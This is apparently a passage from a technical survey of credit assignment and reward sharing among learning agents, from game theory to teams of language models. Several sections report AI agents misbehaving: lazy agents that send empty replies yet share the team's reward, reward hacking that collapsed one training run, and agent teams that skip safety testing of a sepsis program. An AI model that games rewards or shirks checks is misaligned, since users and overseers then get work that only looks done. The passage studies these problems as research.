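Under a difference reward, the best set of actions is always an equilibrium, because no single agent can improve on it. There may be much worse equilibria too. Paccagnan and Marden (2018), in *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation*, compare rewards by the fraction of the maximum value that even the worst equilibrium achieves. In their games, each agent chooses which resources to use, the value of a resource depends on how many agents use it, and effort is free. One example has up to ten vehicles choosing targets, which each vehicle hits with probability 0.8. Shapley credit here splits a target's value equally among the vehicles that chose it:

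| Reward | Guaranteed fraction of maximum value | Lowest fraction in 100,000 random cases |
|---|---|---|
| Difference reward | 55.6% | 71.5% |
| Shapley credit | 56.8% | 74.4% |
| Reward optimised for the worst case | 68.8% | 80.2% |

A difference reward can lead to a lower total than Shapley credit. Suppose agent 1 can fix bug A, worth 1, or bug B, worth 0.99, while agent 2 can fix bug A or a typo worth 0.01. If agent 1 fixes A and agent 2 fixes the typo, the total is 1.01. Under a difference reward, neither agent switches, because agent 1 would lose 0.01 by moving to B and agent 2 would add nothing by also fixing A. With Shapley credit, agent 2 would receive 0.5 for joining A. Agent 1 would then move to B to earn 0.99, and the total would rise to 1.99.

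The difference reward also does worse than Shapley credit when agents are complements. Suppose task P yields a value of 1 with one agent and 4 with two, while task Q yields 2.9 with one and 11.6 with two. If both agents are on P, each gets a difference reward of 3 and would get only 2.9 by moving to Q alone, so both stay. With Shapley credit each gets 2 on P, so one moves to Q and the other follows. Paccagnan and Marden prove that in games of this type, no reward guarantees a larger share of the best possible total value than Shapley credit. For two agents and tasks whose value rises with the square of the number of agents, their formula gives a guaranteed share of 50% for Shapley credit and 33% for difference rewards.

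Chandan and colleagues generated 100,000 value functions with diminishing returns and found that optimised rewards improved on the team reward's guarantee by a factor of 1.144 on average. Difference rewards have the same equilibria as the team reward, so this result applies to them too. They also studied road traffic, where the equivalent of a difference reward is a toll equal to the delay a driver causes others. If each driver has a negligible effect on traffic, these tolls lead to the best outcome. If individual drivers noticeably affect traffic and delays rise linearly with it, total delay can be 3 times the minimum with these tolls, compared with 2.5 times without tolls and about 2 times with the best tolls that depend only on local conditions.

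A guarantee about the worst equilibrium may be a poor guide to where learning agents end up. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) proves that the worst-case equilibria behind standard bounds for congestion games, which include the traffic model, are unstable, so agents starting from almost any other point move away from them. The bad outcomes in the two small examples are stable, but ordinary exploration would usually be enough to escape them. Agent 1 leaves bug A once agent 2 tries it more than 1% of the time, and an agent leaves task P once its partner tries Q more than about 1.3% of the time. The task with two checks is a more serious problem for difference rewards, because an agent leaves the bad outcome there only if its partner contributes more than 30% of the time.

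These comparisons also leave out the effort each attempt takes. With that effort counted and only a single target, the vehicle problem becomes the bug search, where the difference reward does better than Shapley credit.

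## Exchanging rewards between learning agents

A difference reward gives each agent full credit for what it adds, but the rewards generally don't sum to team value. Reward exchange can restore effort without changing the total. Each agent keeps a fraction s of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, write agent i's reward after the exchange as

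ri′ = s·ri + [(1 − s)/(n − 1)] · Σ rj

Here ri is the agent's reward before the exchange, and the sum runs over the other n − 1 agents. Agents share losses in the same way as gains. At s = 1 each agent keeps its own reward, and at s = 1/n every agent gets the group's average reward.

### Effort in the two-agent example

Two agents with b = 0.5 who split team value equally each start with V/2 minus their own cost. After the exchange, agent 1 has

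V/2 − s·e1²/2 − (1 − s)·e2²/2

The value term stays the same, because each agent swaps part of one V/2 for an equal part of another. Only the costs move. Agent 1 now bears a fraction s of its own cost, so it does best where

s·e1 = 3 + 0.25·e2

Agent 2 faces the same condition with the roles reversed, and both choose e = 3/(s − 0.25). Effort is 4 without exchange, 6 at s = 0.75 and the efficient level of 12 at s = 0.5. At s = 0.5, each agent receives half of the value it adds and bears half of the cost, so it weighs value against cost in the same proportion as the team would.

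Agents can also start from Shapley credit and exchange that. Effort is then 6s/(s − 0.25):

| Fraction kept, s | Effort, starting from equal split | Surplus | Effort, starting from Shapley credit | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 40 | 8 | 64 |
| 0.75 | 6 | 54 | 9 | 67.5 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 72 | 12 | 72 |
| 0.4 | 20 | 40 | 16 | 64 |

At s = 0.5, the original division of V no longer matters because each agent receives half of the surplus. Below 0.5, agents put in too much effort. With an equal split and s = 0.4, an agent receives half of the value it adds but bears only 40% of the cost, and the extra effort cancels the entire gain from the exchange.

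The scheme is budget-balanced, meaning that the two agents' payments sum to the team value V. At s = 0.5, agent 1 receives V/2 plus half of its cost minus agent 2's cost. If agent 1's effort costs 72 and agent 2's costs 50, agent 2 transfers 11 to agent 1. Holmström's theorem doesn't rule out this scheme, because the payments depend on costs as well as on team value.

### The designer has to measure the costs

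If the designer can measure V but not the costs, the agents can only swap V/2 for V/2, so effort stays at 4. If the designer can measure half of each agent's cost, an agent at s = 0.5 bears three quarters of its own cost, and effort rises only to 6. The agents could still reach 12 by handing over their entire measured reward, but to choose that share, the designer would have to know how much of the cost the measurement misses.

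Many private costs of AI agents are easy to measure, since tokens and steps can be counted and reward from side tasks is already a number. The team-wide token penalty in *s³* shares one such cost along with value. But some training methods apply the penalty for departing from a reference model directly in the update rather than through the reward, so exchanging rewards would leave this cost with the agent that incurs it.

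Agents that are free to refuse would also need a binding agreement. Both gain from agreeing to the exchange in advance, but once both are working at 12, an agent that kept its whole reward while its partner still handed over half would net 54 instead of 36. A designer who computes the rewards during training can impose the exchange.

### How much exchange is enough

In the worked example, only s = 0.5 gives efficient effort, because effort varies smoothly and any larger s leaves some worthwhile effort undone. When agents choose between a few fixed actions, they may be able to keep more of their own rewards. Willis and colleagues define a game's self-interest level as the largest fraction agents can keep while each still does best by cooperating, whatever the others do.

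In one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player gains 1 by defecting and gives the other player 3 by cooperating. If each player keeps a share s of their own reward and gives the rest to the other, defecting is worth s and cooperating is worth 3(1 − s), so players cooperate if s is below 3/4. With three players, where cooperating gives 1.5 to each of the other two and each player splits the rest of their reward equally between the others, the threshold drops to 3/5. For n players it is 3/(n + 2), or 1/4 for ten players.

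Agents can keep more of their rewards if they direct their transfers to the agents that help them. In a ring where each agent's cooperation benefits only the next agent, each can give a quarter of its reward to the agent that helps it and keep three quarters, however large the ring. In a pipeline of AI agents, each agent would share its reward with the agent whose work it builds on.

*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du et al., 2025) gives an example with graded contributions, which is closer to the effort problem. Four players each have a dollar and can put any part of it into a common fund. The fund triples each player's first 50 cents, doubles the rest, and pays out equally. A player gets back 75 cents per dollar contributed at the higher rate and 50 cents at the lower rate, but gives up only a fraction s of each dollar. Players therefore contribute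 nothing if s is above 0.75, half a dollar if it is between 0.5 and 0.75, and everything if it is below 0.5.

In all these games, cooperating raises the total reward, so sharing all rewards equally always makes cooperation worthwhile. The self-interest level therefore lies between 1/n and 1.

### Three Melting Pot games

For games too complex to solve on paper, Willis and colleagues estimated the self-interest level by training agents. They used three games from Melting Pot, a suite of multi-agent test environments:

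- **Commons Harvest** is a problem of overuse. Seven agents pick apples worth 1 each from six patches. Apples grow back faster when more remain in the patch, but a patch that agents pick clean never recovers.
- **Clean Up** is a problem of underprovision. Seven agents pick apples that grow only if the agents keep a nearby river clean. Cleaning earns nothing directly and takes time away from picking.
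- **Externality Mushrooms** looks like another problem of underprovision. A red mushroom gives 1 to the one of five agents that eats it, a green one gives 2 shared among all of them, and a blue one gives 3 shared among everyone except the eater. Orange mushrooms destroy red ones. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow.

Clean Up is closest to the problem of effort in teams, because an agent that cleans does the work itself but gets only part of the benefit. In Commons Harvest, an agent that picks an apple gets all of it and suffers only part of the damage. The exchange formula treats both problems in the same way, by making each agent's reward depend more on the others' rewards.

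Willis and colleagues tested whether exchange could turn selfish agents into cooperative ones, a harder test than training cooperative agents from scratch. They started with one agent and added others until the game was full, letting each learn from its own reward alone. In Clean Up, the first agent already knew how to clean and pick. They then lowered s in steps until all agents shared rewards equally. Each agent had its own network, and each stage of training lasted 9,000 episodes of 2,000 steps. They repeated the whole process with five random seeds.

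Before any exchange, groups of two to four agents managed Commons Harvest well. With five to seven, the agents quickly ate everything and nothing grew back. Exchange reversed this collapse. The results around the threshold, with standard deviations in brackets, were:

| Fraction kept, s | Total reward, Commons Harvest | Total reward, Clean Up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 208 (231) | – |
| 0.33 | 295 (171) | 3,646 (416) |
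| 0.29 | 540 (45) | 4,173 (374) |
| 0.25 | 510 (48) | 4,613 (439) |
| 0.22 | 524 (30) | 4,289 (674) |
| 0.18 | – | 4,313 (504) |

The self-interest level was taken to be the largest s whose average was not statistically worse than the best average. It was between 0.29 and 0.33 for Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 for Clean Up. Agents could therefore keep about twice as much of their own reward as under an equal exchange, which would leave each with 1/7, or about 0.14.

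The difference between the two games is less certain. Willis and colleagues counted a result as worse than the best one if the p-value was below 0.1. In Clean Up, the p-value at s = 0.29 was 0.06, so with the more common cutoff of 0.05, both games would have the same estimate.

In recordings of Clean Up from before the exchange, three agents cleaned the river at the start of an episode, left when apples appeared, and came back only after pollution had stopped the apples growing. After it, one of the three cleaned full time and picked no apples, and its reward came from its share of the other agents' rewards.

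In Externality Mushrooms, exchanging rewards didn't help, and total reward fell slightly as agents shared more. Willis and colleagues conclude that the game isn't a social dilemma, because green mushrooms are the better choice even for a selfish agent. Eating them makes more grow, and the agent receives a share whenever anyone else eats one. Agents that trained with all five players from the start failed to learn this, because the benefit arrives many steps later, and they ate mostly red mushrooms. Agents that started alone learned it easily, because a lone agent gets the full reward of 2 from a green mushroom instead of 0.4. Sharing rewards would not help the agents that ate red mushrooms, because their problem is statistical and not selfishness.

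None of the three games tests what happens when a designer can't measure what an agent gives up by contributing. An agent that cleans the river picks fewer apples, which automatically lowers its reward.

### Why keeping some of one's own reward can help

In a second set of experiments in Commons Harvest and Clean Up, Willis and colleagues started with agents that had learned the game alone. These agents earned the most at the estimated self-interest level, where they kept somewhat more of their own rewards than under equal sharing. Equal sharing aligns each agent's incentives perfectly with the team's, so it should work best for agents that know exactly what their actions do. Willis and colleagues suggest that tying rewards more closely to an agent's own actions makes learning easier and lazy agents less likely.

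Fully aligning the agents' incentives also failed to solve the coordination problem. In Commons Harvest, seven agents that shared all rewards equally earned less in total than one agent had earned alone. Willis and colleagues point out that all seven would have been better off if six had stood idle in an empty corner while the seventh harvested.

Radke, Larson and Brecht (2023), in *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, found a larger benefit from partial selfishness. They divide agents into teams within a larger system and give each agent a weighted mix of three rewards: its own reward, its team's average and the whole system's average. They call the set of weights a "credo". In their version of Clean Up, six agents formed three teams of two. They tested 21 mixes with eight seeds each, including these:

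| Weight on own reward | Weight on team average | Weight on system average | Average reward per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 230.3 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 305.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 249.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 299.4 |

Agents that weighted their own reward at 0.2 and the system's average at 0.8 earned 33% more than agents with fully shared interests. Purely selfish agents did worst. The best mix is equivalent to an exchange in which each agent keeps a third of its own reward and receives about 0.13 of each other agent's, a ratio of 2.5 to 1. The best ratios in Willis and colleagues' training experiments were similar, at 2.5 to 1 in Commons Harvest and 2 to 1 in Clean Up. Both studies tried only widely spaced values, so the similarity doesn't establish a general rule.

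The gain came from a better division of labour. In a representative run with fully shared rewards, four agents cleaned the river and two picked just over 700 apples each. With the partly selfish mix, two agents cleaned and four picked about 600 each. These counts come from single runs, so they don't match the averages exactly. Sharing within teams produced the same division when the weight on the team was high enough. At a weight of 0.8, two of the three teams each settled on one cleaner and one picker. At 0.6, only one team did so fully, and the agents cleaned too little.

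Radke and colleagues offer two explanations for the excess of cleaners under full sharing. One is that the cleaners received so much reward from the pickers that they had no incentive to pick apples themselves. This is unconvincing, because an agent that maximises reward doesn't stop once it has plenty. If a cleaner's switch to picking would have raised the system's total reward, it would also have raised the cleaner's own.

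The paper's other explanation, that agents find it harder to work out what their actions do when more agents share rewards, fits the theory better. With six agents sharing equally, an agent that picks an apple gains only a sixth of a point, and its teammates' rewards add noise. In the best mix it gains a third of a point and each teammate adds less noise, so it can learn to pick much more easily. Moving into a different role also tends to raise an agent's reward only after others have adjusted, which makes the move hard to discover by trial and error.

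In the worked example, a little selfishness reduces the surplus only slightly. When agents keep 0.55 of their own reward instead of an equal split of 0.5, they choose an effort of 10 instead of 12, and the surplus falls from 72 to 70. A modest improvement in learning can outweigh this 3% loss. If they keep 0.75 (s = 0.75), the loss is 25%, so learning would have to improve much more.

Learning agents can also cooperate when the theory predicts that they won't. Radke and colleagues tested 25 agents in five teams on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with nine combinations of costs and pairing probabilities. Their analysis predicted that agents sharing rewards only within their team would defect in eight of the nine, but the agents learned to cooperate in five. In one of those settings, almost all cooperated even with agents from other teams. Radke and colleagues suspect that frequent good experiences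 with teammates made the agents more likely to cooperate in general.

Full reward sharing does not always cause learning problems. Zarov and colleagues point to earlier research in which agents trained on the team reward alone matched more elaborate credit methods on standard StarCraft tests. Those agents shared the parameters of a single network, so each could learn from the others' experience. Willis and colleagues gave each agent its own network so that agents could take on different roles, but this may have made it harder to learn from a shared reward.

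### "Team spirit" in OpenAI Five

OpenAI used a form of reward exchange in OpenAI Five, the system that beat the world champions at Dota 2 in April 2019. Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a setting called "team spirit", written τ, that blends each hero's own reward ρi with the average over its team:

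ri = (1 − τ)·ρi + τ·(team average)

Some events, such as gaining gold or dying, affected only the reward of the hero involved, while others, such as destroying a tower, rewarded all five. At a team spirit (τ) of 0, each hero learned only from its own rewards, and at 1, all five received the same reward. With five heroes, each keeps 76% of its own reward at a team spirit of 0.3 and 36% at 0.8.

The designers ultimately wanted heroes to act for the whole team, but they started team spirit at 0.3 and gradually raised it to 1. The lower values reduced the noise from teammates' actions, which gave heroes clearer feedback while they learned to move and fight. Mao and colleagues' adaptive rewards for routers use the same idea.

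A smaller experiment supports the early part of this schedule. A team spirit of 0 worked best at the start, and 0.5 worked best once the agents were moderately skilled. The designers expected 1 to be best later in training, but the experiment didn't run long enough to test this. When they retrained the whole system with a simpler schedule, the new system matched the original's skill while team spirit was still 0.8, before the planned increase to 1.

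More sharing may sometimes reduce noise instead of adding it. In the retraining run, skill fell when heroes started using Divine Rapier, a powerful item that drops when its owner dies and that anyone can then pick up. The original system had encountered this item only after team spirit reached 1. The designers suspect that the item made rewards more variable and harder to predict. If an ally picks it up, one hero's individual reward falls and another's rises, while the team average changes much less.

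### Sharing without access to the others' rewards

Recent work has looked for ways to decide how much to share, or to get similar results when agents can't exchange rewards. Urgun and Gungor's simulated chefs learned to cooperate when they in effect exchanged their bonuses at s = 0.5. The researchers also had a language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, redesign the rewards. The language model receives measurements of which actions a reward favours and, in one of the tasks, how it distributes credit. It then rewrites the reward program and tests the changes in short training runs. The final choice depends only on how well the trained agents do the task. In two Overcooked kitchens and a foraging game, this method achieved the highest task return of the designs they compared, including those from the same language model without the measurements.

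The redesigned rewards still require a designer who can observe everything that matters. Agents from different companies may have no reason to reveal their rewards, let alone hand them over. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) trains agents that can see what others do but not what rewards they receive. Each agent learns from experience to predict its own reward, then applies that prediction to the others' situations to estimate how well they are doing. It takes these estimates into account, for example by penalising itself for doing better or worse than the others. The agents don't exchange rewards, but like an exchange, this method gives each one a reason to do work that benefits others.

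A running total of past rewards would make an agent that has just cleaned the river look badly off, even though apples will soon grow, so one version of the method adds an estimate of future reward. In Clean Up and in Escape Room, a game where some agents must lose reward by pulling a lever so that others can leave, the best of these agents matched agents that could see everyone's true rewards. In Clean Up, agents that disliked inequality produced more than their counterparts with true rewards, and the worst-off agent earned more than twice as much. In Commons Harvest, true rewards gave a higher total, though most of the extra went to a single agent.

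These estimates are most reliable when every agent's reward depends on the same visible events in the same way. If one agent pays more per token than another, each would estimate the other's cost using its own price. Agents don't need to report their rewards under this method, but a hidden difference in costs can still distort how much effort they make.

In *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026), an agent learns to predict how its partner will respond to its actions and includes this in its estimate of its own future reward, without using or estimating the partner's reward. Cooperating can then benefit the agent by leading the partner to cooperate later. In a small version of Clean Up, two such agents achieved a high total reward, divided it fairly evenly, and balanced cleaning with picking. Such an agent could also get an independently learning partner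 to cooperate. So far the method works only for pairs, and it relies on a hand-written rule for switching between cooperating and defecting.

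## Credit in teams of language models

The agents that exchanged rewards were mostly small networks that played games. Language models work in text, which is hard to score piece by piece, so often only a team's final answer has a score. Research on dividing that score among a team's members is recent. Zhang's survey, which covers work up to July 2026, lists 56 methods for assigning credit when training language models, only four of which are for teams.

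### One score for every turn

A typical team has a few roles, such as a planner that breaks a problem into steps and a worker that does the calculations or searches the web. A single network often plays every role, with different standing instructions for each. The agents take turns until one gives a final answer, and a checker scores that answer 1 or 0.

Training usually uses group-relative advantages, which are scores normalised over several attempts at the same question. Suppose one attempt out of four succeeds. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the advantage is 0.75/0.43 = 1.73 for the successful attempt and −0.58 for each failed one. Training makes the actions in an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. In the simplest version, every token that any agent wrote during an attempt gets the same advantage.

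Each agent receives the full team reward, so its marginal share is one, but the effect of its work is hard to detect statistically. Suppose the team succeeds 60% of the time when the worker does a real calculation and 50% of the time when it sends an empty reply. Half of the empty replies still get a positive advantage because the team succeeds anyway. The trainer needs about 200 attempts of each kind before the standard error of the estimated difference falls to 5 points, half of the true gap.

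If a designer gives each role its own reward, the roles keep separate incentives even when they share one network. The trainer weights each role's text by that role's advantage, so a worker that received half the score but the full penalty for its tokens would still learn to do too little.

### A lazy agent that receives the full score

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) found a lazy agent in ReMA, an earlier system for mathematics whose agents learned from one shared score (*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*). In ReMA, a "meta-thinking" agent plans and monitors the work, and a reasoning agent carries it out.

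In one of the paper's examples, the agents had to find how many ways there are to arrange the letters of "ELLIPSE". The planner noticed the two Ls but not the two Es, and calculated 2,520 itself. The reasoning agent sent an empty reply and then submitted 2,520. The correct answer is 1,260, which the reasoning agent could have found by counting the letters.

To measure laziness, Zhang and colleagues block the model's attention to one message and compare its predictions for the next message with and without the block. If the predictions barely change, the message had little influence. The method measures influence rather than usefulness, because a misleading message can also change what comes next.

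Both agents had substantial influence before training. As ReMA trained them, the reasoning agent's influence rose slightly and then fell almost to zero, while the planner's grew. Scores on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, were as follows:

| Team | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 75.0% |
| Trained with ReMA | 74.4% |
| Trained with ReMA, plus a prompt against trivial replies | 75.6% |
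| Trained with Zhang and colleagues' method | 78.4% |

The first three scores differ by at most six problems, so they are weak evidence that training harmed the team. A more informative comparison averages scores over seven benchmarks. ReMA raised the team's average from 50.2% to 52.0%, but the same model averaged 55.1% when it trained and worked alone.

Zhang and colleagues trace part of the problem to ReMA's training formula, which divides each turn's update by the number of turns in the attempt to stop long attempts from dominating. Suppose two attempts begin the same way and both reach the right answer, one after 2 turns and the other after 6. Each turn has a weight of 1/2 in the short attempt and 1/6 in the long one. Training therefore reinforces the choice that led to the short attempt three times as strongly as the choice that led to the long one, although both attempts earned the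 same reward.

Their theorem states this in general. Let TS and TL be the numbers of turns in the short and long attempts, and let κ be the size of the long attempt's update relative to the short one's before the division. After the division, the short attempt's update is larger by a factor of

TL / (TS · κ)

This is above one whenever κ is less than TL/TS. In the first 20 steps of training, attempts with empty or copied replies had fewer turns than the others, so reinforcing short attempts also reinforced laziness.

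The division favours short attempts only when they succeed, since a short failed attempt receives a larger penalty per turn. Removing the division reduced laziness but didn't eliminate it.

Peter Sunehag and colleagues had already described lazy agents in 2018 in another kind of multi-agent learning, where agents act at the same time and share a team reward. Once one agent has learned something useful, a teammate's experiments tend to interfere and lower the reward, so the teammate learns to do little. Zhang and colleagues found the same behaviour in agents that take turns, which surprised them because a poor message from one agent also spoils the next agent's work.

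Their own method, Dr. MAMR, removes the division and adds two small credits to each message's advantage. One rewards influence on the next message, averaged over similar messages from different attempts. The other applies when the reasoning agent discards its earlier replies and starts again. It is positive if discarding them makes a correct final answer more likely or an incorrect one less likely. These are the average scores on the seven benchmarks:

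| Model size (parameters) | One agent, trained | Two agents, untrained | ReMA | Dr. MAMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.7% | 30.6% | 42.6% | 48.1% |
| 7 billion | 55.1% | 50.2% | 52.0% | 58.4% |
| 14 billion | 58.1% | 55.4% | 57.2% | 62.5% |

Each part of the method helped. On OlympiadBench, a set of hard problems, the 7-billion-parameter team scored 52.3% with the full method. It scored 47.9% with the division put back, 45.3% without the influence credit and 50.6% without the credit for restarts.

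Fractional credit can't explain the lazy agent in ReMA, because both agents received the full score and neither was penalized for the tokens it used. The only penalty was the usual one for departing from a reference model, and each agent weighed it against the full score. The update rule distorted a correct reward. A designer who finds a lazy agent should therefore check the training formula before changing any agent's share of the reward.

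### SHARP: a team reward plus leave-one-out credit

SHARP, the method in *Who Deserves the Reward?*, trains a planner and several workers that search the web and run code. One model with 8 billion parameters plays all the roles. Each agent's reward has three parts:

- 0.9 times the team's score, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise
- 0.9 times the agent's own credit
- 0.1 times a score for the validity of its tool calls

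SHARP sets a worker's credit to the team's score minus the score after masking that worker's output. This is leave-one-out credit, a form of difference reward, although SHARP's name refers to Shapley credit. The two methods create different incentives. If two workers find the same fact and either would have been enough, Shapley credit gives each 0.5 and leave-one-out credit gives each 0. If the answer depends on both workers, Shapley credit still gives each 0.5, but leave-one-out credit gives each 1.

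The planner's credit is a constant λ times the average of its workers' credits, with negative credits counted as zero. This is neither Shapley credit nor a difference reward, and it can discourage useful checks. Suppose a worker's draft is right 80% of the time, and a checker could repair half of the wrong drafts. Calling the checker raises the team's success rate from 80% to 90%, which adds 0.09 to the planner's reward. But the checker gets no credit when the draft was already right, so the workers' average credit falls from 0.8 to 0.5 and the planner loses 0.27λ. If λ is above 1/3, the planner earns more without the checker.

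SHARP trained on questions from MuSiQue, which require several linked facts, and was then tested on new MuSiQue questions and three other benchmarks. MATPO, another planner-and-worker system, learns from a shared score without credit for individual agents:

| Method | MuSiQue | GAIA-text | WebWalkerQA | FRAMES | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, trained | 45.9 | 28.0 | 7.5 | 30.2 | 27.9 |
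| MATPO | 47.0 | 31.7 | 7.5 | 37.1 | 30.8 |
| SHARP | 50.8 | 33.7 | 8.5 | 37.3 | 32.6 |

The paper's main result is an average gain of 14% over other multi-agent systems, but some of those had no training. The gain over MATPO is 1.75 points, and the largest improvement is on MuSiQue, which also supplied the training questions.

On MuSiQue, accuracy was 47.0% without individual credit, 47.6% with credit for the planner only, 48.0% with credit for the workers only, and 50.8% with both. The test has 200 questions, so either credit alone added only one or two correct answers. Using both added seven or eight, which is more convincing but still a small gain.

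Estimating the credits nearly doubled training time, from 684 to 1,345 seconds per batch, but the trained team used about 8,300 tokens per question instead of 9,100. The share of worker calls that helped rose from 11.0% to 13.0%, and the share that did harm fell from 5.5% to 4.4%. Most calls that neither helped nor did harm were probably wasted, but this measure also gives zero credit to workers that back each other up.

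SHARP doesn't test fractional credit. When a worker's own action raises the team's score by 1, its reward rises by up to 1.8, because the gain counts once in the shared part and again in the worker's own credit. The reward also includes no penalty for the tokens a worker uses. SHARP's advantage over a shared score must therefore come from a clearer learning signal or from the different incentives its extra credits create, not from correcting a share that was too small.

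### Credits that add up to the score

In *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025) propose true Shapley credit for language models. Their example is a team with a planner, an agent that queries a database and an analyst. To find out what the team would have achieved without the analyst, the designer replays the original run up to the analyst's first turn. The other two agents then write new messages, while the analyst does nothing or follows another fixed baseline. The designer repeats this for every group of agents to calculate credits that sum to the team's score.

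The next step divides each agent's credit among its messages. A judge model labels a message +1 if it fits the agent's overall contribution, 0 if it is neutral and −1 if it works against it. An agent with k messages gives each one a fraction

1/k + w(s − s̄)

of its credit, where s is the message's label, s̄ is the agent's average label and w sets how much the labels matter. Suppose an agent has a credit of 0.6 and three messages labelled +1, 0 and −1. With w = 0.25, the messages receive 0.35, 0.20 and 0.05. A wrong label moves credit between one agent's messages but doesn't change what any agent receives in total.

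A failed run scores zero, so there is nothing useful to divide. Yang and colleagues instead have a judge search for the first message that made the run go wrong. They then train the model to prefer a corrected version of that message. Later attempts to repair the damage don't count as errors.

Credits that sum to the score don't always prevent free-riding, although Yang and colleagues say they do. When agents prefer to put in less effort and every agent is essential, Shapley credit is an equal split and leads to the same underinvestment. Yang and colleagues also say that an agent that duplicates another's work gets almost no credit. This is true of leave-one-out credit, but Shapley credit rewards duplicated work, which is why too many agents searched for the same bug in the earlier example.

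This scheme could produce marginal shares below one more easily than the other credit schemes for language models described here. But Yang and colleagues' paper is purely theoretical and includes no experiments.

### Reading credit from a transcript

*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) estimates Shapley credit from a single run, which avoids rerunning the task without some of the agents. A language model traces each point that scored in the final answer back to the messages that introduced or developed it. The method then finds the smallest sets of agents that could have supported each point and calculates Shapley credit from those sets.

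Suppose agent B supplies a key fact, agent C rewords it, and agent E uses B's original version in the answer. The answer didn't need C's version, so B and E each get half the credit and C gets none.

Jiang and colleagues tested this on 50 medical questions with teams of three agents. They compared it with leave-one-out credit and with a language-model judge that read the run and assigned credit directly. The reference was exact Shapley credit, calculated by scoring all seven possible groups. Rank agreement is 1 if a method puts the agents in the same order as the reference:

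| Method | Rank agreement | Error | Model calls per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley credit | 1 | 0 | 95.9 |
| Tracing points to agents | 0.81 | 6.6 | 13.7 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.58 | 15.1 | 54.8 |
| Judge model | 0.48 | 12.9 | 13.7 |

The test made contributions easy to trace, because the agents worked on separate parts of each question and didn't respond to each other. Jiang and colleagues also left out scoring criteria on which the judge contradicted itself. If the agents' contributions had simply added up, leave-one-out credit would have matched Shapley credit exactly. The weak agreement between the two suggests that some agents covered the same points or that scores varied between runs.

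In four more complex workflows, Jiang and colleagues corrupted one agent's output at a time. Corrupting the agents with the most traced credit usually caused the largest drop in the score. The exceptions included agents that contributed little content but could bring down the whole system if they failed. A reward based on traced content would give such an agent little reason to be careful.

Jiang and colleagues only measured the credits and didn't train agents on them. Training on a model's judgments can fail. When Zhang and colleagues had a separate model score each turn in ReMA, training collapsed after 30 steps. They attribute the collapse to reward hacking, in which the agents learn to raise their scores without doing better work, but they tried only one such setup.

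A judge that reads only the transcript also can't always tell whether an action helps or harms on average, however good its judgment is. Zhang's survey proves this with a case like the following. An agent runs a search only when some hidden condition holds, and the team always succeeds. Perhaps the runs with a search would have failed without it. Or perhaps the search made no difference in those runs and would have ruined the runs in which the agent skipped it. The transcripts and scores are the same either way. To find out whether searching helps, the designer has to restore the same situation and try both actions.

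### Work that is nobody's job

Agents can also neglect shared work when nobody is dividing a reward. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders. All were Claude models with no further training. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. The two goals conflicted, so the agents had to choose between them.

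Teams caught fewer cases than single agents. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, 36 for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. More capable models didn't always have larger gaps. In a second task, where agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the others had gaps of 12 to 17 points.

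Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. The manager gave each coder one part of the program. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the whole program on real data, to discover that it missed patients, and to try to fix the problem once they had discovered it. Averaged over the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. Among runs that were alike in these three behaviours, the difference was only 4 points, so the behaviours account for 84% of the gap.

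The 84% is suggestive but not conclusive, because Srinivasan and colleagues didn't assign these behaviours at random, and the model that labelled the transcripts had access to each run's outcome. In the recommender task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification and to make a coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to edit any file. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible didn't reliably help, and neither did peer review, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems.

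The study doesn't directly test the effect of reward shares. The agents had the same goals, received no rewards and had no stated penalties for effort. In a simple model, this kind of neglect can arise even when each agent receives the full team reward. Suppose any agent can test the program, which lowers its own payoff by 0.3, and one test adds 1 to team value. A lone agent would always run the test. In a team, each agent prefers to leave the test to someone else. If the agents are alike and can't coordinate, there is an equilibrium in which each tests at random, with a probability that makes the chance of nobody else testing 0.3. The chance that nobody tests at all is then 9% with two agents and 25% with eight.

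Splitting credit equally raises the chance that nobody tests to 36% for two agents. In a team of eight, nobody ever tests, because each would receive only 0.125 for work that costs 0.3. Naming one agent as the tester solves the problem under a team reward, but with equal shares in the team of eight, the named agent would still lose by testing. Srinivasan and colleagues' safety lead worked without any reward, which suggests that their agents were following their assignments rather than weighing a share of the benefit against a cost.

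### One agent for each user

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studies agents that don't have a common goal. Each agent acts for a different user, and all depend on one limited resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. The paper compares these agents with a coordinator, a single agent that serves every user.

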